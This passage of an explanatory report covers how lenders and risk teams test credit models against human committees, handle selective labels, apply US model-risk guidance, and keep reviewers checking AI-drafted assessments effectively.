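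The lender has to estimate h, m and r from past forecasts. Five years of annual forecasts provide only five pairs of errors, so any estimate of their correlation is little better than a guess. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that Bates and Granger's weights perform poorly in practice, and that simple combinations repeatedly beat sophisticated ones. The risk team can at least try several plausible values.

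| Committee's typical error | Model's typical error | Correlation | Weight on the model | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 0 | 0.80 | 4.4% |
| 2 points | 1 point | 0.25 | 0.88 | 4.6% |
| 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 0 | 0.50 | 3.5% |
| 1 point | 2 points | 0 | 0.20 | 2.6% |

In these examples, the answer depends much more on which side has been more accurate than on the correlation. The committee may believe that the last row describes it, but only a record of its forecasts can show whether it does.

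The team should also correct any bias before it combines the figures. If the committee's past forecasts were 1.5 points too low on average, its 2% becomes 3.5%, and the first row's estimate rises to 4.7%. If the gap between the two sides is very large, the team should look for the cause instead of averaging. With typical errors of 2 and 1 and no correlation, a gap of 3 points is unremarkable, but a gap of 8 would suggest that someone is biased or has misunderstood the question.

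Correlation also matters when the lender chooses a model. A model with a typical error of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 with the committee leaves the combined error at 1. A slightly worse model, with an error of 1.1 but no correlation, would lower the combined error to 0.96. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the more general point that an AI system can become more accurate by getting better at things the expert already knows, which adds little to the expert's decisions. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that negative correlation is the most favourable case, where a decision-maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement.

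### A year of parallel running

To get a proper record, the lender runs the model alongside the committee for a year. For each application, the committee writes down its own probability of default and its provisional decision, and the risk team stores the model's estimate separately. The committee and the risk team share these figures only after both are recorded. The committee then makes the final decision and, if it overrides the model, records why.

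If the committee saw the model's figure first, nobody could tell later whether it had agreed with the model or copied it. Recording a view first may also improve the final one. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 people recruited online to estimate the risk that real loan applicants would default. People who saw the model's estimate straight away closed 68% of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the model. People who gave their own estimate first, then revised it after seeing the model's, closed 82%.

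Even the first estimates in that second group were better than those of people who never saw the model, apparently because the group had learned from the model's estimates on earlier applicants. Such learning is good for the committee's decisions but complicates the test, because the committee may also start to share the model's mistakes, which would raise r and make a second opinion less valuable. The risk team should therefore compare r in the first few months with r at the end of the year.

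Some evidence is available before the year begins. The team can build the model on loans from 2018 to 2022 and test it on loans from 2023 and 2024, which is called an out-of-time test. A test on a random fifth of the loans would be easier to pass, because the building data and the test data would include loans from the same months. If a factory closure ruined a dozen nearby shops in 2021, the model could learn from ten of them and then appear to predict the other two. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) cites earlier research on loans from the US company LendingClub that warned of this leakage of information into the test when time periods are mixed.

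The portfolio's total default rate for one year is weak evidence about whether the committee or the model forecasts better, even when one predicted 2% and the other 5%. If the committee's typical error is 2 percentage points and the model's is 1, and the errors are uncorrelated and follow a bell curve, the committee would still come closer than the model in about three years out of ten.

Individual loans provide more evidence. The team groups the 2,000 loans by the model's estimated probability of default and checks whether each group's actual default rate matches the estimate. The table shows two possible results.

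| Model's estimate | Loans | Expected defaults | Defaults in result A | Defaults in result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 50 |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| 9% | 300 | 27 | 25 | 15 |
| 14% | 200 | 28 | 30 | 10 |
| All loans | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The model's total is exactly right in both cases. In result A, each group also defaults at roughly the predicted rate. In result B, every group defaults at 5%, so the model has the right average but does not distinguish risky borrowers from safe ones. In that case, the lender could use it to decide how much money to set aside against losses, but not to decide whom to lend to.

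The lender also needs to compare the model with the committee on the same loans. It can score each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0. A 9% estimate scores 0.09² = 0.008 if the borrower repays and 0.91² = 0.83 if the borrower defaults. The side with the lower average score has forecast better.

Both sides should agree in writing, before the year starts, on how they will judge the results. For example:

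- The model must have a lower average squared error than the committee.
- In each group, the number of defaults must fall within two standard deviations of the expected number, a range that would contain about 95% of results if the model were right.
- If the model passes, the committee will need a specific reason to approve a loan against its recommendation. If it fails, the risk team will rebuild it before anyone relies on it.

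They also need to set a date to stop counting defaults. A loan approved in December has until the following December to default, so the full results on new loans arrive a year after the trial ends.

Even a good test can let a flawed model through. For the 300 loans rated at 9%, the allowed range is about 17 to 37 defaults. If the true risk in that group were only 7%, the model would still pass more than four times in five. A model that ranks borrowers correctly can also fail, because a recession may push defaults above the allowed range in every group.

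The team should report these results to the committee for groups of loans, not one loan at a time. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned each loan's outcome immediately after estimating its risk became less accurate than people who saw only the model's estimate. After seeing the first outcome, many of them moved towards estimates of 0% or 100%, as if a good forecast had to be certain.

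### What the override log can prove

The lender earns about $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $25,000 on a default. It therefore breaks even when the probability of default is 2,000 ÷ 27,000, or about 7.4%, and the model recommends declining any loan above 7%. During the year, the committee approved 120 loans that the model rated at 9%. The override log groups these loans by the reason the committee gave.

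| Reason for approval | Loans | Expected defaults at 9% | Actual defaults | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific new fact, such as a signed contract | 30 | 2.7 | 1 | +$33,000 |
| General experience | 90 | 8.1 | 9 | −$63,000 |

The pattern is what one would expect if private information is valuable and a vague feeling of confidence is not. But the numbers are small. If the new facts were worthless and all 30 borrowers really had a 9% risk, the chance of at most one default would be

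0.91³⁰ + 30 × 0.09 × 0.91²⁹ ≈ 0.059 + 0.175 ≈ 23%.

A committee with no useful facts would get a result this good nearly one year in four, so the log is only weak evidence that this committee had any. Two more defaults would have turned the $33,000 profit into a loss of $21,000.

Ten times as many loans with the same default rate would provide strong evidence. If the facts were worthless, the chance of 10 or fewer defaults in 300 loans would be about 1 in 10,000. But at 30 such overrides a year, the committee would need ten years to collect 300, and by then both the model and the committee's membership would probably have changed.

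The committee has not yet shown that its general experience improves on the model, but the 90 loans approved on experience don't prove that experience is worthless. If it had cut the true risk of default from 9% to 6%, which would make the loans profitable, there would still be about a one in eleven chance of nine or more defaults.

The lender can make the log more reliable by having someone sort the reasons into the two groups before any loan has had time to default. Someone who already knows that a loan failed may decide that the contract behind it was never very specific. The groups may also differ in other ways. For example, firms that can produce a signed contract may be better run, and the contract itself may add nothing. Random blocking, which Zalando used for discounts, would help little here because the lender never learns whether a blocked borrower would have repaid.

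### Loans that nobody made

The log contains only loans that the lender made. Suppose that 400 applicants received a 9% rating, and the committee approved 120 and declined 280. Nobody knows how many of the 280 would have defaulted. This is the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces it to evaluation data coming from the same decision system that people want to improve.

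Ten of the 120 approved borrowers defaulted. If none of the 280 declined applicants would have defaulted, the rate for all 400 would be 2.5%. If all of them would have, it would be 72.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but the lender can't rule them out from its records without making assumptions. Assuming that declined applicants are like approved ones with the same rating would be wrong if the committee had correctly identified and declined the riskiest of them. As *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, when decision-makers know things that are missing from the data, the data alone can give only a range of answers.

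Lenders often have many more rejected applications than loans with known results. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), LendingClub's records for 2012 contain 53,367 loans with a known result and 337,277 rejected applications. The two sets of records also measure different things, since the amount on an issued loan may be lower than the applicant asked for, while a rejected application shows the full request.

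*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data to measure how misleading it can be to test a scoring model only on loans approved in the usual way. Monedo, a lender where several of the researchers had worked, approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way. These were very risky small loans, so the gap at an ordinary bank could be much smaller. Testing only on loans approved in the usual way made the models look better than they were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of borrowers, such tests were wrong by about 0.12.

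The lender has several partial remedies:

- **Approve a few declined applicants at random.** Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how serious the problem was. The imaginary lender would get only 6 to 14 loans from its 280, enough to notice a disaster but not to tell a 9% risk from a 6% one. It could make these loans smaller to limit the losses, and should leave out anyone whom the debt would clearly harm.
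- **Compare a strict panel with a lenient one.** Suppose chance decides which panel sees each application. Out of 100 similar applicants each, the strict panel approves 40, of whom 2 default, and the lenient one approves 70, of whom 8 default. The extra 30 approvals brought about 6 extra defaults, a rate of 20%. This works only if the lenient panel would approve everyone the strict panel approves. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) lists such disagreement between decision-makers among the standard ways to learn about rejected cases.
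- **Fill in the missing results statistically.** Kozodoi and colleagues gave each rejected applicant a possible outcome based on an existing risk score, and averaged over many such guesses. This cut the error in judging their models from 0.12 to 0.01. In simulations, it worked less well when people had overruled the score using information missing from the data, which is exactly what this committee does.

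Another statistical correction uses a fact that predicts default but had no influence of its own on who got a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a published credit study and a much larger one and found no usable fact of this kind in either. A sensible lender chooses borrowers using every predictor of default it can find, so few are left for the correction.

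Crude guesses about whether rejected applicants would have repaid can be worse than leaving those applicants out. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on the assumption that every rejected applicant would have defaulted, its ranking score fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Their best method raised the score from 0.80 to only 0.82. Better testing was worth more to the lender than better guesses in training. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that using their evaluation method to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profit by about 8%.

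### Following the model on the right loans

Once the model has a record, the committee should rely on it more where it performs better. Green and Chen tested whether people do this, with the 732 people who assessed loans and another 1,156 who estimated whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. They presented the model in five ways for each task, which made ten cases. People relied more on the model's more accurate estimates in only one case, where the loan estimates came with an explanation. They relied less on the more accurate estimates in three cases, and there was no clear relation in the other six. Participants could not judge the model's overall accuracy in any of the ten.

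Part of this failure was unavoidable. The researchers measured accuracy by what happened to each person, and a sound 20% estimate looks bad whenever the borrower defaults. Everyone also used the same model, so its accuracy varied between participants largely because of which 40 cases each one saw. And the participants were members of the public, not loan officers. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a committee will discover a model's strengths just by using it.

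The share of recommendations that the committee follows is a poor measure of how well it uses the model. Suppose the model and the committee disagree on 100 applications, and the lender could learn the true result of every one. The model is right on 70 and the committee on the other 30. The table compares three committees.

| How the committee decides | Follows the model | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
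| Always gives way | 100 times | 70 |
| Gives way on 70 picked at random | 70 times | 58 |
| Gives way on 70, of which the model is right about 65 | 70 times | 90 |

The last two committees rely on the model equally often, but one makes 42 mistakes and the other 10. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the loss from following a model too often or too seldom from the loss from following it on the wrong cases. They re-analysed an experiment that used law school admission test questions, in which the original researchers suspected that people had relied on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

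A committee with that problem needs to know where the model fails. Telling it to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would help little. The risk team could show the committee separate calibration tables for builders, shops and restaurants, and for new and established firms.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten counted how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. Another ten also considered what people thought before they saw the advice. They measured how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right resisted wrong advice. This second approach avoids crediting people for following a model they already agreed with. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22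 studies, so these measures have had little testing on professionals.

They are also difficult to use in lending. If the committee first wants to approve a loan but declines after seeing the model's 9% estimate, nobody learns whether changing its mind was right, because the loan is never made. If it first wants to decline but approves after seeing a 3% estimate, the lender will see whether the borrower defaults. The lender therefore needs the random approvals to learn anything about the model's influence on refusals.

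### Crises too rare to test

None of these tests can establish what would happen to the portfolio in a severe crisis. Suppose the model implies a 1-in-50 chance each year of a recession that ruins a fifth of the borrowers, while a committee member thinks the chance is 1 in 10. The probability of ten years without such a recession is 82% if the model is right (0.98¹⁰) and 35% if the committee member is right (0.9¹⁰). Ten such years would therefore favour the model by little more than 2 to 1.

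The weights from ordinary years don't apply in a crisis either. The model's typical error of 1 point was measured in years when a few per cent of borrowers defaulted, and in a crisis it could be wrong by 10 points. The model's errors may also become more correlated with the committee's. If the model was trained on data from a decade of low interest rates, and the committee gained its experience in the same decade, a sharp rise in rates could lead both to make similar errors.

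A stress test estimates what a crisis would do to the lender, without estimating how likely the crisis is. The team might assume that interest rates rise by 3 points and building work falls by a third, and then work out which borrowers could no longer pay. The team can also work backwards from the lender's own failure. With $8 million of capital and a loss of $25,000 per default, the lender could survive 320 defaults, or 16% of its loans. But property prices would probably fall in the same crisis, so the buildings that secure the loans would sell for less. If each default cost $35,000, the lender could survive only 228 defaults, or about 11%.

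The committee may be more useful for finding links between borrowers than for forecasting next year's defaults. Its members may know that six of the borrowers depend on the same developer, or that several shops would lose most of their customers if one factory closed. They can point out these links without estimating how likely the factory is to close, and the risk team can check the links against contracts and invoices.

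A second model, built on different assumptions, can show how much the predicted default rate depends on the assumptions. A model fitted to the lender's own records might predict that 7% of borrowers would default in a severe recession, while one based on national business failures after the 2008 financial crisis might predict 18%. Finding out why they differ is more useful than averaging them to get 12.5%, a figure that neither model supports. The first may treat each failure as a separate event, for example, while the second reflects firms bringing down their suppliers. Even if both models had predicted 7%, their agreement would be reassuring only if they had not relied on the same calm years.

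The lender can survive the 7% case but not the 18% case. Without deciding which model is right, it could raise more capital, or lend less to builders and the firms that depend on them, until it could survive the 18% case too. Both options cost money every year, and the committee may reasonably object to paying to prepare for a crisis that might never come. With the stress test and the rival model, the committee can at least weigh that cost against a specific danger.

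## Keeping the risk team's own judgement: bank guidance and generative AI

The imaginary lender's tests resemble those that US supervisors recommend to banks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7.

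### Effective challenge and validation

SR 26-2 defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need expertise, independence, and enough standing and influence to bring about change. People often have some of these without the rest. An analyst who notices that a default model confuses builders with restaurants has the expertise, but she is hardly independent if the model's developer decides her bonus. An outside consultant may be expert and independent but have no power to delay the launch. The risk staff in JPMorgan's investment office in 2012 mainly lacked standing.

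The agencies also expect business managers to question a model's methods or assumptions, "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected", and think these exchanges improve both the model and people's understanding of it. On this view, the purchasing director's complaint about the late invoices is a normal part of testing. But managers seldom complain about a welcome surprise, such as JPMorgan's halved value at risk, so reviews can't depend on complaints alone.

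Validation under SR 26-2 includes two kinds of check that suit different models:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns how developers built the model, including its assumptions, the data they chose and the judgements they made. If the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened. The lender's table of expected and actual defaults is an example. If a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the same comparison helps to show how good that judgement was.

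For a model of severe crises, which has almost no outcomes to analyse, validation depends mainly on conceptual soundness.

The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models.

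Banks may feel less free than this suggests. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, points out that the agencies had called SR 11-7 guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule.

### The gap for generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. It also excludes agentic AI, which can take actions such as making a payment. In a footnote, the agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. The guidance therefore covers a bank's model for estimating the risk of loan default, but not a language model that explains the estimate to the lending committee.

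According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". It is not clear that they have.

By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already raising AI in every routine examination and asking how banks structure human review, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. The agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not required particular practices. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September an umbrella group for state supervisors published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

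On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. Like SR 26-2, it creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

Under the framework, a bank may classify a system by what could go wrong, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple program that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

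This makes sense for payments, but it could lead a risk team to underrate the risk of a drafting tool. Even if a language model can only write text, a committee may approve a loan because of a sentence the model wrote. The team should classify the tool by the most serious decision that its drafts inform.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two forms of human control in the framework. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance.

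The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" it. Many risk teams are now trying the same arrangement.

### How risk teams use AI

Most surveys from 2026 describe cautious use. *Risk managers go softly-softly on AI adoption* (Ye, 2026), which draws on a study of 52 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that enterprise risk teams, which look at risks across a whole bank, were still testing most of their uses of AI in September. *Four in five banks use AI to manage op risks* reports that 81% of banks in another Risk.net study used AI for at least one area of operational risk (losses from failed processes, systems or people). Most of that use was also experimental.

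AI adoption looks more advanced in a survey of chief risk officers by the ProSight Financial Association, a banking industry body, in which 54% said their institutions had AI in production. But that figure covers the whole institution, and only 48% expected to have AI deployed in risk work within two years. The successful uses included monitoring for financial crime and generating reports.

Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management* reports that 39.6% of risk departments at 48 central banks did not use AI. The rest used it mostly for research, drafting and transcription. Outside banking, Smart Industry's *AI has yet to reach full adoption across most GRC teams* (2026) reports on a survey of 126 North American staff in governance, risk and compliance. AI was experimental at 44.4% of their organisations, part of specific tasks at 25.4%, embedded across workflows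 at 13.5% and absent at 16.7%. The survey came from Onspring, which sells software to such teams and presumably had an interest in showing higher adoption.

Drafting with generative AI will probably spread because it saves time, which many teams lack. Risk.net's study found that enterprise risk teams were taking on new subjects such as AI and geopolitics, while most reported flat or falling staff numbers (Santos, 2026, *ERM’s influence is growing as its ranks are shrinking*).

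### One assessment, from documents to committee

Suppose the food company's purchasing director now wants a three-year contract with the packaging supplier alone. The risk team has to write a short assessment for the management committee. The team uses a language model to read 60 documents and write a first draft.

Someone who knows how much stock the company holds has to frame the question for the language model. The company's plants keep ten days' stock of packaging, so a delivery that comes six days late counts as late in the risk model but doesn't stop production. The committee therefore needs to know how likely a delay of more than ten days is during the contract. If someone just asks the language model whether the supplier is risky, it will write a competent general essay that doesn't address this.

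**Checking the sources.** The draft makes 40 factual claims and cites a page for each. Suppose three claims are wrong. If a colleague checks ten claims at random, her chance of finding at least one of the three is

1 − (30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 59%.

She should therefore check every claim that the conclusion depends on and use random checks only for the rest.

Even checking all 40 claims would not reveal a missing document. One claim is that the supplier must pay the full cost of any delay, and the cited page of the contract confirms it. A later amendment caps the payment at €50,000, but nobody put it in the folder. The team can catch this if, before looking at the draft, it lists the documents that ought to exist.

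**Adding context.** After hearing the director's objection, the team reruns the risk model without the invoices that the software change delayed, which lowers the estimated chance of a late delivery next quarter from 30% to 27%. The team also obtains the signed agreement with the supplier's new investor. The investment makes bankruptcy less likely, but it may not make deliveries more punctual.

**Stating a conclusion.** The company's records contain 24 quarters in which this supplier or a similar one delivered more than five days late. In three of them the delay exceeded ten days. The chance of such a delay next quarter is therefore about 27% × 3 ÷ 24, or 3.4%. If that risk stays the same and the quarters are independent, the chance over the contract's 12 quarters is

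1 − 0.966¹² ≈ 34%.

The director is right that the supplier will probably cause no serious trouble next quarter, but a one-in-three chance of a stopped production line is a good reason to hire a second supplier. The risk model recommended the same thing because 27% is above its 20% threshold, although the 27% measures something different. The 34% is also uncertain, since it would be 13% if only one of the 24 quarters had included a delay of more than ten days. A named member of the team has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough and defend that decision to the committee.

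A language model could do the arithmetic and might suggest several of these steps, but the team still has to decide which question matters to the company and take responsibility for the conclusion. The team can gradually lose that role if the model's drafts are usually good.

### When errors become too rare to look for

Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system becomes more reliable, a company has to pay people more to keep checking it. The company's leaders may then rationally delay adopting the AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or stop checking and accept occasional failures.

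The rarer errors are, the larger the reward needed to make checking worthwhile for a reviewer. Suppose that a proper check finds every error in a draft and takes effort that the reviewer values at $20, and that the company pays her a reward whenever the final version is correct. If 1 draft in 10 contains an error, checking raises her chance of the reward by 10 percentage points, so the reward has to be at least $200. If 1 draft in 100 contains an error, it has to be at least $2,000. The company would also have to pay it for almost every draft, including all those that needed no correction.

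In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), the general version of this result is that the expected payment must be at least

C ÷ p,

where p is the probability that the AI makes an error and C depends on how much effort the company wants. This holds for any payment that rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, including payment based on random spot checks. More complicated schemes might cost less. The minimum that Yin and colleagues proved for them grows only with the logarithm of 1 ÷ p, so it might double, instead of growing tenfold, when errors fall from 10% to 1%. But it still has no upper limit.

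Checking less is sometimes the right response to fewer errors. If a bad draft would cost the company $100,000, a $20 check is worth making as long as more than 1 draft in 5,000 contains an error. If a bad draft would cost $500, the same check is worth making only if more than 1 in 25 does. The paradox is harmful when errors are rare but very expensive, as they often are in a risk team's work.

These results are theoretical and assume that people weigh only pay against effort. Risk staff may also check carefully out of pride or fear of blame. However, there is some evidence that people do become less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a pre-registered experiment (one with a plan fixed in advance), which indicated that people are more likely to leave the work to an algorithm when its advice is very good.

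Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in drafts. Suppose the company secretly puts an error into 5% of drafts and pays the reviewer a $400 bonus for each one she finds. Checking then earns her $20 per draft on average, which makes it worth her effort however reliable the AI becomes. Companies that pay people to label data already check the labellers' work in a similar way, by including questions with known answers.

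A risk team would have to remove every planted error before the draft reached the committee. The errors would also need to be realistic, or reviewers would learn to find only artificial ones. Changing a number is easy, but the missing contract amendment was a more dangerous error. The team could imitate that error by removing a document from the folder, or it could reuse the AI's past mistakes.

How a company describes AI may also affect how well managers check its work. In an experiment with more than 1,200 managers, some heard an AI system described as an employee and others as a tool. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the label barely mattered to most. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those who heard "employee" found about 16% fewer errors. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* adds that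 managers were 44% more likely to rely on others to double-check the work. The 16% figure needs confirmation because it comes from a subgroup of roughly 280 people, split between several versions of the experiment, but risk teams lose nothing by calling the system a tool in the meantime.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who wants to check a draft must also know how to do the work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how people lose that skill. In its basic version, people learn only from cases in which the AI fails, and they forget when they leave cases to it. To keep their skill constant, they must work on at least this share of cases themselves:

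h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ).

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from a failure, and γ is how fast their skill fades. If φ is four times γ and the AI fails in 25% of cases, people must work on half of all cases. That share rises to 83% at a failure rate of 5%, and to 96% at 1%. For radiology, the paper's figure is more than nine scans in ten.

A risk team that followed this advice would hardly use AI at all. But the result depends on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. The paper also considers the case where they do learn something. The required share then still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn as much from a correct output as from a failure. The rise can be very small, though. If people learn half as much from a correct output, the required share in the same example rises only from 29% at a 25% failure rate to 33% at a 1% failure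 rate.

How analysts check drafts therefore matters. An analyst who works out her own answer and compares it with the draft probably learns from both correct and incorrect drafts, but she probably learns from neither if she just skims the fluent text and approves it. Nobody has measured φ or γ for risk analysts, so a team can't use the formula to work out how many assessments to write by hand.

### One AI checking another

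Because checking takes time, some companies have a second AI system do it. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the research firm GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading, and 26% reported financial losses as a result.

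The 56% is less alarming than it looks. It is the share of leaders who had made at least one such decision, not the share of decisions that went wrong, and many leaders have presumably also made a major decision based on a colleague's mistake.

A second system helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose 5% of the claims in a draft are wrong. If the second system catches 80% of them, 1% of claims will still be wrong. If it makes most of the same mistakes as the first and catches only 20%, 4% will still be wrong, but the committee may believe that someone has checked the draft. SR 26-2 warns about the same problem in ordinary models, which can fail together if they rely on common data, assumptions or methods.

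A second system is safest when used for narrow checks, such as whether the cited page contains the number in the draft, because a person can quickly confirm any mismatch. Neither system would detect the missing amendment if both used the same folder. Banks seem to recognise some of these limits. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that almost a third of banks have partly automated their testing of generative AI, and that some use a language model as the judge but few let it approve a system by itself.

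### Penalties for overriding AI

A person who finds a mistake may still keep quiet if disagreeing with the AI is bad for her career. Mirko Kremer and Hossein Nikpayam of the Frankfurt School and Francis de Véricourt of ESMT Berlin, two German business schools, tested this in a laboratory. Some participants played decision-makers, who received an AI recommendation and could follow it or use their own judgement. Others played managers, who then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Managers could see all the recommendations, one or none, depending on the version of the experiment.

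A 2025 press release distributed by ResponseSource describes a laboratory experiment in which managers paid lower bonuses to people who departed from the AI's recommendation, even when the departure was justified and led to a better result. The release doesn't give the number of participants or how much lower the bonuses were. It also concludes that many organisations rely on AI too much, which a laboratory experiment can't establish.

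Even a moderate penalty for overriding the AI could stop a good analyst from acting on her own judgement. Suppose she earns $100 for a correct decision that follows the AI, $60 for a correct override and nothing for a wrong decision. She thinks the AI has a 60% chance of being right and her own answer has a 90% chance. She would earn $60 on average by following the AI and $54 by overriding it, so she would follow it, even though she expects the company to do worse.

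People can also worry about looking too dependent on AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the US to sort images into categories using AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback affected their chance of a longer contract. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and they did the job measurably worse.

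The two experiments are compatible, since one measured what managers rewarded and the other measured what workers did when watched. Together they suggest a risk team should be careful about who sees its override log and how they use it. Staff will defer to the AI if a senior manager treats a high override rate as stubbornness, and they will find things to change if she treats a low rate as laziness. She should instead judge staff by the reasons they recorded before the outcome was known and by the results over many cases.

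### Which remedies researchers have tested

**Recording one's own view first** has the best evidence. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who did this made more accurate final estimates than those who saw the model's estimate straight away. But they were estimating a single number, and no one has tested whether the same habit improves a risk analyst's review of a four-page draft.

It could also backfire, because people become attached to their own forecasts and give too little weight to advice. An analyst could limit this by writing a short private note of her expected conclusion, her main reason and a fact that would change her mind before she opens the draft. She would then have something to compare with the draft, but no public position to defend.

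**Separating the model's output from the team's interpretation** is only advice. SR 26-2 supports the idea in general terms, since it encourages people who use a model's output to communicate its limitations and supplement it with other analysis. The paper on the packaging supplier might label its main statements like this:

| Statement in the committee paper | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 30% chance of a delivery more than five days late next quarter | Risk model |
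| 27% without the delayed invoices | Risk model, run again by the team |
| Summary of the supplier's accounts | Language model, checked against the accounts by a named analyst |
| 34% chance of a delay of more than ten days during the contract | Team's calculation from 24 past quarters |
| The new investor makes bankruptcy less likely | Team's judgement, based on the signed agreement |
| Hire a second supplier | Team's recommendation, with the name of the person responsible |

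A committee member who disagrees can then see whether she disputes the risk model, the calculation or the recommendation. The team can also check each part later. If deliveries are late about as often as the risk model predicted, but never by more than ten days, the model was sound and the team's calculation needs revising. No experiment has yet shown that committees make better decisions with such labels.

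**Naming who may override, and on what grounds,** has partial support. In the trade-credit experiment by Costello and colleagues, lenders invited to act on private information got better results overall, but they also received other help, so how much the stated grounds contributed is unknown.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a 2020 theoretical analysis by Susan Athey and colleagues, which showed that people have less reason to gather useful information if the AI usually decides. A company may therefore do better by leaving the decision with a person, even when the AI predicts more accurately.

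A policy that names someone who can overrule the AI proves little by itself. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* advises companies to log disagreements and check whether that person has ever overruled it. A year without overrides might mean that the AI was excellent or that nobody dared to object. The team can learn more by having a second analyst assess a random sample of the cases where the AI's recommendation was accepted, without knowing what it recommended.

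Supervisors may otherwise never learn whether the AI is better than they are. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a mathematical analysis by de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan in which people fail to learn this because they verify the AI selectively and experiment too little.

**Practising without the tool** rests on common sense and the model of skill loss, but no experiment has shown how much practice a risk analyst needs. A team could start by choosing one assessment in ten at random and having one analyst write it without AI while another writes it with AI. A senior reviewer who doesn't know which is which could then record the errors and omissions in both. This would double the work on those assessments, but it would give the team practice. Over a few years, the team would also learn whether the drafting tool improves its reports and whether its analysts can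 still manage without it.
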